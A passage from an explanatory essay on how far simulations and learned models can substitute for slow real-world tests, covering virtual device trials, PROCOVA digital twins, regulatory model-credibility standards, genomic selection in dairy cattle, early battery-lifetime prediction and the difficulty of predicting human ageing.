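- None of the 82 real patients had received a flow diverter, so the comparison tests only the overall rate. A program that picked 75% of the patients at random and called them successes would match the overall rate just as well, yet it would be wrong about more than a third of individuals.

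The simulation was more informative about differences between patients. At normal blood pressure, it predicted success in 92% of aneurysms without a side branch and 71% of those with one. Other clinical studies had already linked side branches to failure, which supports the model. The simulation also predicted that high blood pressure makes failure about twice as likely, which none of the three human trials had reported. Each aneurysm can be simulated at both normal and high blood pressure, so nothing else differs between the groups. Doctors can now look for this effect in real patients.

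### X-rays of virtual breasts

FDA researchers ran a simulated trial called VICTRE to compare two ways of X-raying the breast. Ordinary digital mammography takes a flat picture, while tomosynthesis combines pictures from several angles into a three-dimensional image. In the human trial that VICTRE imitated, which took about four years, 31 radiologists read both kinds of image from 326 women.

Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, generated 2,986 virtual patients and inserted tumours or clusters of tiny calcium specks into about two thirds of them. A program simulated X-rays passing through the tissue to the detector, and 30 simulated readers looked for the lesions. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a reader would rate an image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without.

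This chance rose from 0.90 with mammography to 0.96 with tomosynthesis, a gain of 0.059. In the human trial it rose from 0.82 to 0.86, a gain of 0.043. The researchers had adjusted the lesions until accuracy with mammography resembled published results, so the 0.90 for mammography isn't an independent prediction. The gain is, because they fixed the models beforehand and didn't look at the results for tomosynthesis while developing them.

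For calcium specks, tomosynthesis was better by 0.027 in the simulation but worse by 0.047 in the human trial, although the human result could be due to chance. Badano and colleagues consider tomosynthesis clearly better at showing the specks, and suggest two reasons why the human trial didn't find this. The human trial counted any lesion with some calcium in it as calcified, and its patients could move, while virtual patients stay still. The specks were less than 0.2 mm wide, so a slight movement could blur them, and patients have more time to move during tomosynthesis because the machine takes 25 pictures instead of one. If movement explains the difference, the simulation overstates the advantage for real patients.

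The computing took about two weeks, around one-hundredth of the time the human trial took. But the whole project, including building and testing the models, took 1.75 years, which was only 2.3 times faster than the human trial. A second trial with the same software could be much quicker.

VICTRE saved the time needed to recruit women, X-ray them twice and use a biopsy or later examination to confirm who had cancer. The researchers know where the tumour is in a virtual breast because they put it there. The trial didn't measure whether finding more tumours prevents deaths, which depends on how tumours grow and respond to treatment over many years.

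### Physics and healing

Blood flow and X-rays follow well-known equations, and their effects appear at once. A heartbeat lasts about a second, so simulating three heartbeats is enough to compute the flow through a new mesh. Engineers can also check the result the same day with a model artery on a laboratory bench.

Healing after the operation takes much longer. Clots form and change, and cells grow over the mesh at a rate that may depend on the patient's age. Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues say that simulating results a year later isn't feasible because the body's long-term response is too poorly understood. They simulated clotting in four virtual patients, but times in the simulation don't correspond to real ones, so it can suggest what kind of clot will form but not whether it will take a week or a year.

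The 35% threshold does not account for healing, so the predicted success rate isn't tied to a particular time after treatment. In the human trial with the longest follow-up, 74% of aneurysms had closed after six months, 87% after a year and 95% after five years. The predicted rate of 75% is close to the six-month result but 20 points below the five-year result.

Early results don't reliably predict later ones either. In that trial, the share of aneurysms still open halved between six months and a year, from 26% to 13%. About one in 20 was still open after five years, compared with the one in 2,000 or so that would have been if the share had kept halving every six months. Some aneurysms evidently resist closing, and a model fitted to the first year's averages would have missed them.

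### Digital twins of trial participants

A digital twin can also predict how a trial participant would have fared without the new treatment. To build one, developers train a model on data from patients in the control groups of past trials, who received a placebo or the usual care. The model then uses each new participant's initial measurements to predict that person's result at the end of the trial. This prediction is called a prognostic score.

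The trial still has a real control group. PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, uses the scores to reduce the noise in the comparison. The analysis fits the equation

$$Y = a + bT + cM + \text{error}$$

where Y is a participant's actual result, M is the score, and T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others. The number b is the estimated effect of the treatment.

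To see what this saves, suppose that results vary between people with variance σ² and that each group has n members. The difference between the two averages then has variance 2σ²/n. If the correlation between score and result is r, the score accounts for a share r² of the variation, which leaves

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-r^2)$$

A trial can therefore reach the same precision with a fraction 1 − r² of the participants. The table shows the saving for a trial that would otherwise need 1,000 participants, recruits 50 a month and follows each for 18 months.

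| Correlation r | Participants needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 38 months |
| 0.3 | 910 | 36 months |
| 0.5 | 750 | 33 months |
| 0.7 | 510 | 28 months |
| 0.9 | 190 | 22 months |

All of the time saved comes from recruitment. Even a nearly perfect score doesn't shorten the 18 months of follow-up, because it predicts only what happens without the treatment. To learn what the treatment does, researchers still have to give people the drug and measure them at the end.

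Actual savings have been at the lower end of the table. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) cites a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which the scores cut the unexplained variance by about 9–15%, which corresponds to r between 0.3 and 0.4. For another Alzheimer's trial, *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) reports that the control group could have been 20% smaller. If the two groups were originally the same size, that would mean 10% fewer participants overall.

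Statisticians already get some of this saving without a twin by adjusting for simple measurements such as age and a patient's first memory test. If those measurements accounted for 15% of the variation and the twin for 25%, the twin would reduce the number of participants from 850 to 750, or by 12%.

PROCOVA's main advantage is that an inaccurate prognostic score does little harm. Suppose the model predicts that untreated patients' memory scores will fall by five points, but they fall by four. If digital twins replaced the control group, a useless drug would appear to save one point. With a randomly chosen control group, the model makes the same error in both groups, so the error cancels and the drug correctly appears useless. This holds as long as the prognostic score uses only measurements from before treatment and the investigators fix the method in advance.

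A bad score can still make a trial too small. If investigators plan for r = 0.5 and recruit 750 people, but r turns out to be 0.3, the trial's chance of detecting the drug's effect falls from the planned 80% to 72%. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) therefore recommends measuring r on similar patients whose data weren't used in training, then planning with a somewhat lower value.

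The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, endorsed the method with conditions in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). Brandt's *Covariate Adjustment* (2023) summarises the opinion. PROCOVA could make trials more precise when the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as a memory score. The EMA regards it as a special case of ordinary covariate adjustment, and applicants should justify why it is better than the simpler version. The opinion doesn't cover how to build PROCOVA's predictive model.

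Take-up has been slow. European regulators had seen only a few applications that combine many measurements into one such score, according to notes from their May 2026 meeting with drug-industry statisticians (EFSPI, 2026).

### How regulators judge a model

How much evidence a regulator wants depends on how the model will be used. For medical devices, the main standard is V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Developers first state the context of use, including what the model will contribute to the decision. They then rate model influence, which is how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the combined rating, the more thoroughly developers have to test the model.

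The diabetes simulator had very high influence in 2008 because the FDA had no other evidence about the new algorithm. An error could do only limited harm, since staff would be watching the patients and could stop the pump. If a company used the same simulator to sell an algorithm for home use without a human trial, the simulator's influence would be no greater, but an error could kill people in their sleep. PROCOVA's scores have much less influence because the result still comes from comparing real groups.

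The testing includes checking that the program solves its equations correctly, estimating how uncertain the inputs are, and comparing predictions with real observations. These observations have to be relevant to the context of use. For example, a bench test of blood flow supports a claim about flow but provides little evidence about clotting a year later.

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends this kind of risk-based assessment for models built on physics or known mechanisms. It builds on V&V 40 and doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA proposed a similar approach for AI that supports decisions about drugs, in which developers also define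 the context of use and rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. The draft doesn't cover AI used only to discover drugs, where a poor prediction wastes laboratory time but doesn't by itself put patients at risk.

Neither document sets one accuracy standard for all models, because the accuracy needed depends on how a model is used. The heart-rhythm models, for instance, would need new validation before anyone used them to predict slow damage to heart muscle.

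### Long-term effects of new treatments

Suppose a company designs a new flow diverter and wants to know how many aneurysms it will have closed after five years. Nobody has five-year results for the device to compare with a prediction. This is Kelly's objection applied to medicine, and it is correct about that particular comparison.

However, the company could test a model of healing on older devices, whose long-term results are already known. It could give the model only the information available on the day of the operation and check whether it predicts that 74%, 87% and 95% of aneurysms close after six months, one year and five years. If the model passed such tests for several devices without being changed between them, there would be some reason to trust its predictions for the next one.

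How far a simulation can be trusted depends on what is new about the device. If it has a finer mesh of the same metal, the main change is in the flow, which engineers can compute and check on a bench. If it has a coating that changes how cells grow over the mesh, the old records don't contain the new growth rate.

Few treatments have long and detailed records, which limits this kind of test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that correctly predicted the long-term results of ten out of ten past treatments could still be wrong about one new treatment in four. A more intelligent system might build a better model from those ten records, but it would still have to wait for an eleventh.

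Early results from the new treatment also help test the model. If a model predicts how a clot will grow from week to week, its predictions can be compared with scans from the first few months, and a large error would be obvious long before five years had passed. This works less well for harm that starts late. Patients taking fialuridine seemed well for eight weeks, so a model that predicted they would stay healthy would have passed every check during that time.

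Regulators can also approve a treatment based on a simulation and early results, and keep collecting data afterwards. Patients then get it years sooner, but they bear the risk if the model is wrong. Someone with a fatal disease and no other options might reasonably accept that risk, but it would be much harder to justify for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

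## Predicting how dairy cattle will perform from their DNA

Many Western countries have recorded dairy cows' milk yields since the end of the 19th century (Cole, 2025, *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*). Since 2009, US breeders have combined such records with DNA tests to judge a bull at birth. Before that, they had to wait about five years for his daughters to produce milk.

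### Waiting for the daughters

A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters, a method called progeny testing. Schaeffer (2006) gives the timetable in a draft of *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle*. Breeders mated a one-year-old bull with several hundred cows. His daughters were born nine months later and began to give milk only after having their first calves at two. The first estimate of the bull's worth came when he was four, and breeders decided whether to keep him about seven months later. Schaeffer (2008), in *Bull Selection Strategies Using Genomic Estimated Breeding Values*, allows six years from birth to result.

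The test needed many daughters. Each one gets a random half of her father's genes, and her yield also depends on her mother, her feed and her health. If the heritability h² is the share of the variation in yield that comes from inherited differences, the records of n daughters give an estimate with

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n}{n + (4-h^2)/h^2}$$

Reliability is the squared correlation between a bull's estimated and true genetic worth. At a heritability of 0.3, about the value for milk yield, an estimate based on one daughter has a reliability of 7.5%, and an estimate based on 100 daughters has a reliability of 89%. In Schaeffer's example, based on Canadian Holsteins, the industry tests 500 bulls a year at 50,000 Canadian dollars each and keeps perhaps 20.

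Breeders could also score a newborn calf by averaging his parents' values. But full brothers then get the same score, even though they inherit different genes.

### Adding up marker effects

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, showed how DNA could tell the brothers apart. Their method, now known as genomic selection, uses markers, which are places where the DNA of different animals varies. Few markers affect milk themselves, but a marker close to an important gene usually passes to the calf together with that gene. From animals with known records, a program estimates how much each copy of a marker variant adds to or subtracts from the yield. A newborn calf's score is then

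$$\hat g = \sum_j x_j\,\hat\beta_j$$

where $x_j$ is the number of copies the calf carries at marker j (0, 1 or 2) and $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose three markers have effects of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 kg of milk a day. A calf with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 kg. His brother, with 1, 2 and 0 copies, scores 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 kg.

The hard part is estimating the effects, because there are far more markers than animals with good records, and countless sets of effects fit those records equally well. Meuwissen and colleagues compared several solutions on simulated animals, whose true genetic worth they knew exactly. When they kept only the markers with the largest apparent effects, they overestimated those effects, and the predictions had an accuracy of only 0.32. (Accuracy is the correlation with true genetic worth, or the square root of reliability.) It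 worked much better to keep every marker and assume that each effect is probably small. In its simplest form, this means choosing the effects that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is animal i's record and λ sets the penalty for large effects. This approach reached an accuracy of 0.73, and a version that let some stretches of DNA matter more than others reached 0.85.

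The calculation is a learned predictor, like AlphaFold, rather than a simulation of growth or milk production, so using it doesn't require knowing how a gene changes an udder.

### A test on bulls with later daughters

VanRaden, Van Tassell and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability of genomic predictions for North American Holstein bulls*, tested the method on real animals. They estimated the effects of 38,416 markers from 3,576 bulls born before 1999, using only the results available in August 2003. They then scored 1,759 younger bulls and compared the scores with how the bulls' daughters had performed by 2008.

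Averaged over 27 traits, the DNA predictions had a reliability of 50%, compared with 27% for the parents' average. At a heritability of 0.3, reaching 50% without DNA would take records from about 12 of a bull's daughters. A reliability of 50% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.71 (its square root), well below the 0.85 from the simulated animals. VanRaden and colleagues' theoretical calculation also overestimated the reliability in real cattle, at 63%.

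The DNA test helped most with traits for which a single daughter's record is least informative. For daughters' fertility, which has a heritability of only 0.04, the test added as much information as records from 35 extra daughters, compared with nine for protein yield.

These figures describe a bull's genes. An individual cow's milk yield is much harder to predict, because reliability has to be multiplied by heritability. With a reliability of 50% and a heritability of 0.3, the score accounts for only 15% of the variation in yield between cows. That is enough for choosing a bull who will have thousands of daughters, since the other influences on yield largely average out across them.

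*Genomics and where it can take us* compares the 2012 scores of 642 Holstein bulls with their 2014 scores, by which time each had at least 50 daughters. Bulls that ranked high in 2012 generally still ranked high in 2014. The later scores probably still included some of the DNA information, which would make the agreement look better than it was.

### Why an earlier, less accurate score can win

Breeders calculate yearly progress with the breeder's equation:

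$$\text{gain per year} = \frac{i\,r\,\sigma}{L}$$

Here i is the selection intensity (how far above average the chosen parents score, in standard deviations), r is the accuracy of the scores, σ is the spread of true genetic worth, and L is the generation interval (the average age of the parents when their offspring are born).

VanRaden (2008) expected most fathers to be two years old instead of six. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.71 as a result, accuracy divided by the generation interval (r/L) rises from 0.16 to 0.36, and progress more than doubles. Because the interval is a third as long, selecting on the early score gives faster progress as long as that score is more than a third as accurate as the late one.

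For a whole breed, the calculation adds up i × r over four groups of parents (the fathers and mothers of bulls, and the fathers and mothers of cows) and divides by the sum of their generation intervals. In Schaeffer's draft, the total of i × r hardly changes, but the sum of the intervals falls from 24 years to 6, so progress nearly quadruples. This estimate was too optimistic because the draft gives bulls an interval of one year, while a bull mated at one year old becomes a father at 21 months. The published version, *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle* (2006), predicts that progress will double.

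Something close to a doubling did happen. Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, measured US Holsteins by net merit, an index in dollars that combines milk, health, fertility and other traits. The table gives the parents' average age and how far their net merit exceeded the breed's average.

| Parents | Age, 2006–10 | Age, 2011–16 | Advantage, 2006–10 | Advantage, 2011–16 |
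|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | $370 | $521 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 | 5.3 | $256 | $387 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 | 3.0 | $192 | $350 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.7 | 3.5 | $27 | $32 |
| Total | 21.0 | 14.9 | $845 | $1,290 |

Dividing the total advantage by the total age gives a gain of $40 a year in the earlier period and $87 in the later one. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports almost the same change, from $40 to $85, for bulls on the market.

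Wiggans and Carrillo credit the doubling mainly to shorter generations, but the table suggests that better parents mattered at least as much. Shorter generations alone would have raised the yearly gain by 41%, and better parents alone by 53%. The parents probably improved partly because a DNA test costs much less than a progeny test, so breeders can choose from many more calves. DNA testing also improved breeders' estimates for mothers, who have too few daughters for a proper progeny test.

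Some of the increase might have come without DNA tests, since the yearly gain had already tripled from $13 in the early 2000s. Brown Swiss cattle, a rough comparison, had the same technology in the same years, but far fewer of them had a DNA test on record. By the same calculation, their gain rose by only about a fifth.

Shorter generations don't guarantee proportionately faster genetic progress either. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that the generation interval for French Holstein bulls halved while their yearly genetic gain rose by only 33%. Gain per generation must therefore have fallen by about a third.

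*Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle* (Cole and Null, 2026) reports that the generation interval for US Holsteins had fallen to 2.2 years by 2026. It can't fall much further, because calves still take as long to mature and pregnancies are no shorter. Cole thinks only advanced laboratory methods, such as breeding from embryonic stem cells, could get past this limit.

### Old records and new ones

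The bulls in VanRaden and colleagues' study had an average of 1,949 daughters, more than 10 million in all. Breeders had already waited for those daughters to grow up and give milk. Laboratories could then use stored frozen semen to read the DNA of bulls born as early as 1952 and match it to their daughters' performance.

Adding more tested bulls improved the predictions more than adding more DNA markers did. When the number of bulls used to make the estimates rose from 1,151 to 3,576, the share of variation in net merit that DNA explained beyond the parents' average rose from 4 to 17 percentage points. The 4-point figure is uncertain because predictions from the smaller set were tested on only 251 young bulls. Using a quarter of the markers gave about 80% of the benefit.

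Predicting an additional trait is much easier once a large set of animals has both DNA data and performance records. Few farms measure how much each cow eats, for example, but data from the cows whose intake is known can be used to estimate feed efficiency in every genotyped animal.

Although the US database now holds more than 10 million genotypes, Cole says that continued data collection is clearly necessary for further improvement. But breeders no longer have to wait for records from a bull's daughters before using him. Those records arrive years later and improve the estimates for the calves born by then. Using bulls this early works because a mistake does limited harm. If a bull turns out worse than predicted, he leaves some disappointing daughters and breeders stop using him.

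### Decay over generations and between breeds

Without new records, the predictions get worse. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes swap pieces, which can separate a marker from the gene it stands for. If this happens with probability c in each generation, the association left after t generations is

$$D_t = D_0\,(1-c)^t$$

Seven generations have passed since US genomic selection began. If recombination has a 1% chance per generation of separating a marker from a gene, 93% of their association remains after that time, but if the chance is 10%, only 48% does. Markers on a modern chip are much closer together than either figure implies. However, many Holsteins share long stretches of DNA from a few popular bulls, so a marker can also pick up the effects of genes farther away, and those associations weaken sooner. Calves also become less closely related to the animals used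 to estimate the markers' effects, which reduces accuracy further.

*Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* reports that accuracy fell substantially over generations when the estimates were not updated. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* reports that, in simulated livestock, accuracy fell more slowly with one of four methods when the data included causal variants responsible for 80% of the genetic variation. Including variants responsible for only 5% made no difference to the decline. For milk yield and most other traits, the effects are spread over so many genes that finding the variants responsible for 80% of the variation would be very difficult.

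Predictions lose more accuracy when applied to another breed than when applied a few generations later. In *Accuracy of genomic breeding values in multi-breed dairy cattle populations*, marker effects estimated in Holsteins predicted the breeding values of other Holsteins with an accuracy of 0.44 to 0.62, but the accuracy for Jerseys was close to zero. The same marker can sit beside a helpful version of a gene in one breed and a harmful version in another. The exception was the percentage of fat in milk, probably because one gene has a large effect on it in both breeds.

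Later methods did somewhat better. *On the use of whole-genome sequence data for across-breed genomic prediction* reports an accuracy of 0.17 to 0.25 for Australian Red cows, using only data from other breeds, and a second method improved on this. These figures understate the true accuracy because the predictions were compared with the cows' own yields, which only roughly reflect their genes.

### Inbreeding and the limits of selection

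Breeders who all choose the highest-scoring animals tend to choose animals that are related to each other. The inbreeding coefficient is the share of an animal's DNA where both copies come from the same ancestor. In North American Holsteins it averaged 0.12 in 2011 and 0.15 by 2016, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. The 2011 average is about the level for a calf whose parents are half-siblings with no other shared ancestors. With shorter generations, any increase per generation adds up faster over the years.

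Inbreeding makes recessive diseases more common. These diseases affect only animals with two faulty copies of a gene. The same DNA tests identify carriers, and Wiggans and Carrillo list 27 recessive conditions that breeders can avoid by not mating two carriers. The tests also show how much DNA a possible pair actually shares.

Plenty of variation remains to select from. Cole and Null calculated that an imaginary Holstein with the best version of each chromosome found in the breed would have about 2.5 times the net merit of the best real animal. But the calculation assumes that marker effects keep adding up far beyond anything in the records, and Cole and Null warn that they may not. Such a cow might be unable to keep her body temperature steady or to eat enough to support her milk yield. No cow like her has ever lived, so existing records can't settle this.

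## Predicting ageing in batteries and in people

To find out how long a new lithium-ion battery lasts, battery makers charge and discharge it until it wears out, which can take months or years. Machine-learning models can now often estimate the result from the first few days or weeks of the test. Nobody can yet make a comparable early estimate for a treatment meant to slow human ageing.

### An early signal in the voltage

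In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) wore out 124 batteries of one commercial model. They fast-charged the batteries in 72 ways and discharged them all in the same way. A battery's life ended when its capacity, the amount of charge it can hold, fell to 80% of the nominal value. Battery lives ranged from about 150 to about 2,300 cycles.

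Capacity itself gives almost no early warning. After 100 cycles, 81% of the batteries held slightly more charge than at the start. The useful signal is in the voltage, which falls as a battery discharges. Let $Q_n(V)$ be the charge that the battery has delivered in cycle n by the time its voltage has dropped to V. The change between cycles 10 and 100 is

$$\Delta Q(V) = Q_{100}(V) - Q_{10}(V)$$

The model uses the variance of ΔQ, which measures how unevenly the curve has changed. Batteries with a larger variance died sooner. If ΔQ is −0.01 ampere-hours at every voltage, the variance is zero. If ΔQ is instead 0, −0.03 and 0 at three voltages, the average is the same but the variance is 0.0002.

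A model using only this number predicted lifetimes with an average error of about 15% on 43 test batteries, and 11% on 40 more that the team tested after building the model. Severson and colleagues report an error of 9.1% for their best models, which also used measurements such as temperature and internal resistance. Always guessing the average lifetime would have given an error of 30% to 36%.

The signal probably works because these batteries contain more graphite than they need. Early losses of graphite change the voltages at which the battery stores lithium but not how much it can store. Once too little graphite is left, lithium metal builds up on the graphite's surface during charging, and capacity drops quickly. The model learned the link between variance and lifetime from 41 batteries that the team had already run to failure, and it doesn't represent any of this chemistry.

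### Searching 224 ways to charge

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used a similar model to look for the best way to charge the same kind of battery to 80% in ten minutes. They had 224 candidate protocols, each a different sequence of currents. Their equipment held 48 batteries at a time, and wearing one out took about 40 days. Testing each protocol on three batteries would have taken 14 batches, or about 560 days.

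The search took 16 days. Stopping each test after 100 cycles and predicting the rest cut a batch from 40 days to four, which alone would have reduced the total to 56 days. An algorithm that chose which protocols to test next saved a further 40 days. It favoured protocols that looked promising or whose results were still very uncertain, and it never tested 117 of the 224.

To check the results, the team ran five batteries to failure on each of nine protocols. At about 40 days per battery, this took longer than the search. The search had ranked about 33 of the 36 pairs of protocols correctly. The model predicted lives that were too long, probably because these batteries had aged in storage, but finding the best protocol only requires the right ranking. Batteries on the protocols the search recommended lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 on protocols based on published advice.

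### New chemistries and real driving

All these batteries were the same model, and the laboratory kept them at 30 °C. A manufacturer usually wants to know about a design that nobody has worn out yet.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried this on 123 large cells of eight types, some with silicon in one electrode or extra nickel in the other. They trained their system only on public data from small cylindrical cells. A physics-based model uses a new cell's first 50 cycles to estimate 14 properties, such as how easily lithium moves through each electrode. A learned predictor then estimates the cell's lifetime from these properties and how they change.

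The system needed early tests on only 51% of the cells and inferred the other lifetimes from its own predictions. Its average error was 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would cut the evaluation from 1,333 days to 33. But they defined the end of life as 90% of initial capacity instead of the usual 80%, so the predictions didn't have to reach as far ahead. The battery company Farasis supplied the cells and paid for the work, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026).

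*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) covers more kinds of battery. Its developers trained a general model on 13 collections of lithium-ion data, and its error on other batteries from those collections was about 15%. Its errors on sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial lithium-ion batteries were high until the developers gave it some lifetimes from the new type, which meant wearing out a few of those batteries first. Zhang and colleagues avoided this, perhaps because of their physics-based step, although their cells were all lithium-ion.

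Irregular use makes battery ageing harder to predict than new materials do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols*, tested batteries in the laboratory under simulated random highway driving, at temperatures from −10 to 70 °C. The one-signal model from 2019 had an error of 76%, about the same as guessing the average. The fuller 2019 model had an error of 32%, and their new model 27%. When every discharge is different, a change between cycle 10 and cycle 100 may reflect the driving instead of the wear.

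Standard tests can also give the wrong lifetime. In *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (Geslin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), batteries that followed realistic driving patterns lasted up to 38% more full cycles than batteries discharged at a constant current with the same average. Geslin says in Technology Networks' *Real world data shows EV batteries outperform lab predictions* that a private car is parked so much that time ages its battery more than use does. A laboratory can fit ten years of driving into a few months by cycling the battery without a break, but it can speed up ageing at rest only by heating the battery, which may make it age differently.

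Checking predictions of battery ageing on the road requires a reliable measure of wear, which cars often don't provide. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, followed 1,114 electric vehicles for about a year. For vehicles with suitable slow-charging records, they measured capacity from how much charge the battery absorbed between fixed voltages. Capacity differed by about 25% between the most and least heavily used quarters of the light commercial trucks. The health shown by the trucks' own software differed by only 0.4 percentage points, so a model fitted to those readings would capture almost nothing about wear.

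Even good records of older products can fail to predict how a new one will behave. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used past records to forecast hard drive failures. For new drive models with no failure history, it predicted 769 failures, but 126 occurred. The effects of a drive's age were also hard to separate from those of the calendar year, because newer and perhaps better drives kept arriving. The predicted chance of a drive lasting 15 years varied by up to 18 percentage points depending on how the two were separated. Studies of human ageing have the same problem, since today's 80-year-olds grew up with different food, medicine and smoking habits from today's 40-year-olds.

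### What a simulation of human ageing would need

A mechanistic simulation of a person growing old would need equations for how damage builds up in each tissue, how the body repairs it and how a failing organ harms the others. It would also need a starting state, including mutations scattered among trillions of cells. Existing simulations cover parts of human physiology over short periods, such as a few minutes of heartbeats or a day of blood glucose, but they don't model ageing.

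Simulating ageing atom by atom is infeasible, because 80 years contain about $10^{24}$ steps of two femtoseconds. Optimists reply that a superintelligence would use a simpler model at each scale, as weather forecasters do for clouds. Biologists don't yet have such models for an ageing kidney, and someone would have to watch tissues age to develop them.

### Death rates, clocks and health records

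Some things about human ageing are already easy to predict without a simulation. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. If x is a person's age, the yearly death rate is roughly

$$\mu(x) = a\,e^{bx}$$

The death rate doubles about every eight years, so b is ln(2)/8, or 0.087, and an 80-year-old is about 32 times as likely to die within a year as a 40-year-old. Among 100,000 people with a yearly death rate of 2%, typical of age 70, there is a 95% chance that between about 1,910 and 2,090 will die in the next year, barring an event like a pandemic. The law doesn't predict which of them will die or explain why the rate doubles.

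Epigenetic clocks make predictions for individuals. They use methylation, small chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. If $m_j$ is the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at site j, a clock calculates

$$\text{predicted age} = w_0 + \sum_j w_j m_j$$

Steve Horvath's 2013 clock estimates a person's age from a weighted sum of DNA methylation levels at 353 sites, the same kind of sum as a bull's genetic score. It is typically off by less than four years. Its medical value depends on whether people it estimates to be older than they are fall ill or die sooner. A clock that always gave a person's exact age would be medically useless, because a birth certificate already provides that information.

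Researchers therefore designed later clocks to track health directly. They fitted GrimAge (2019) to deaths in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in Massachusetts for decades. DunedinPACE (2022) estimates how fast a person is ageing, and was fitted to 20 years of changes in the organs of about 1,000 New Zealanders born within a year of each other. A laboratory can now calculate either measure from a blood sample, but only because these studies had already followed other people for decades as they aged or died.

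Health records can supply a more detailed forecast. European researchers trained Delphi-2M, a model published in 2025, on the records of about 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Given a person's past diagnoses and a few facts such as whether they smoke, the model estimates their future rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can generate possible medical histories for the next 20 years. When the researchers tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without refitting it, it still worked, though less accurately.

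### Untreated decline and the effect of a treatment

Suppose a person will live $Y_0$ more years without a drug and $Y_1$ more years with it. The drug's effect is

$$Y_1 - Y_0$$

Gompertz's law, the clocks and Delphi-2M all estimate $Y_0$, or something close to it, because they are fitted to data from people who never took the new drug. Giving someone the drug and reading the clock again provides a reliable estimate of $Y_1$ only if the reading still predicts the outcome as it did before. It may not, because a drug may change the reading without changing the damage behind it, or do harm that the reading doesn't capture.

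This has happened with HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which is a much better understood measurement. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72% in a trial of some 15,000 patients, and a model fitted to untreated people would have predicted a large benefit. Instead, 93 patients died on the drug and 59 without it, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, among other effects, so the patients taking it differed from people with naturally high HDL.

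Two epigenetic clocks gave different results in the CALERIE trial, in which about 220 healthy people either ate normally for two years or tried to cut their calories by a quarter. Those on the diet cut them by about 12%. DunedinPACE showed their ageing slowing by 2% to 3%, while GrimAge showed no clear change. DunedinPACE may respond sooner, or it may pick up an effect of dieting that has little to do with lifespan. Only a much longer follow-up could show which explanation is right.

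The battery models largely avoid this problem because their makers trained them on batteries given different treatments. Severson and colleagues charged batteries in 72 ways and ran them to failure, so their model learned how different kinds of charging affect lifetime. The new protocols that Attia and colleagues tried were of the same kind. When the batteries were used in a different kind of way, as in the random driving tests, the simple signal no longer predicted lifetime. The equivalent experiment in people would assign 40-year-olds at random to dozens of treatments and follow them until they died, which would take about 40 years, compared with about 40 days for batteries.

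### Two studies of underfed monkeys

Researchers have come closest to such an experiment with rhesus monkeys, which often live into their late twenties in captivity. Mice live longer when they eat less, and in the late 1980s two American groups began testing whether monkeys do too. Both gave some of their animals about 30% less food than the others. The University of Wisconsin study had 76 monkeys, and the National Institute on Aging (NIA) study had about 120.

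In 2009, after 20 years, the Wisconsin group reported that 5 of 38 underfed monkeys had died of age-related causes, compared with 14 of the 38 that ate freely. These counts excluded deaths the researchers judged unrelated to ageing, such as those under anaesthesia. With all deaths included, the difference was not yet statistically clear. By 2014 that difference was clear, and the monkeys that ate freely were dying at about 1.8 times the rate of the others. But in 2012 the NIA group had reported no difference in survival.

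The two groups then compared their data, and in 2017 they published a joint explanation. The experiments had differed in several ways:

- Sugar made up about 28% of the Wisconsin food and 4% of the NIA food.
- The Wisconsin comparison monkeys could eat as much as they liked for most of the day, and many became heavy. The NIA ones received measured portions that kept them from getting fat.
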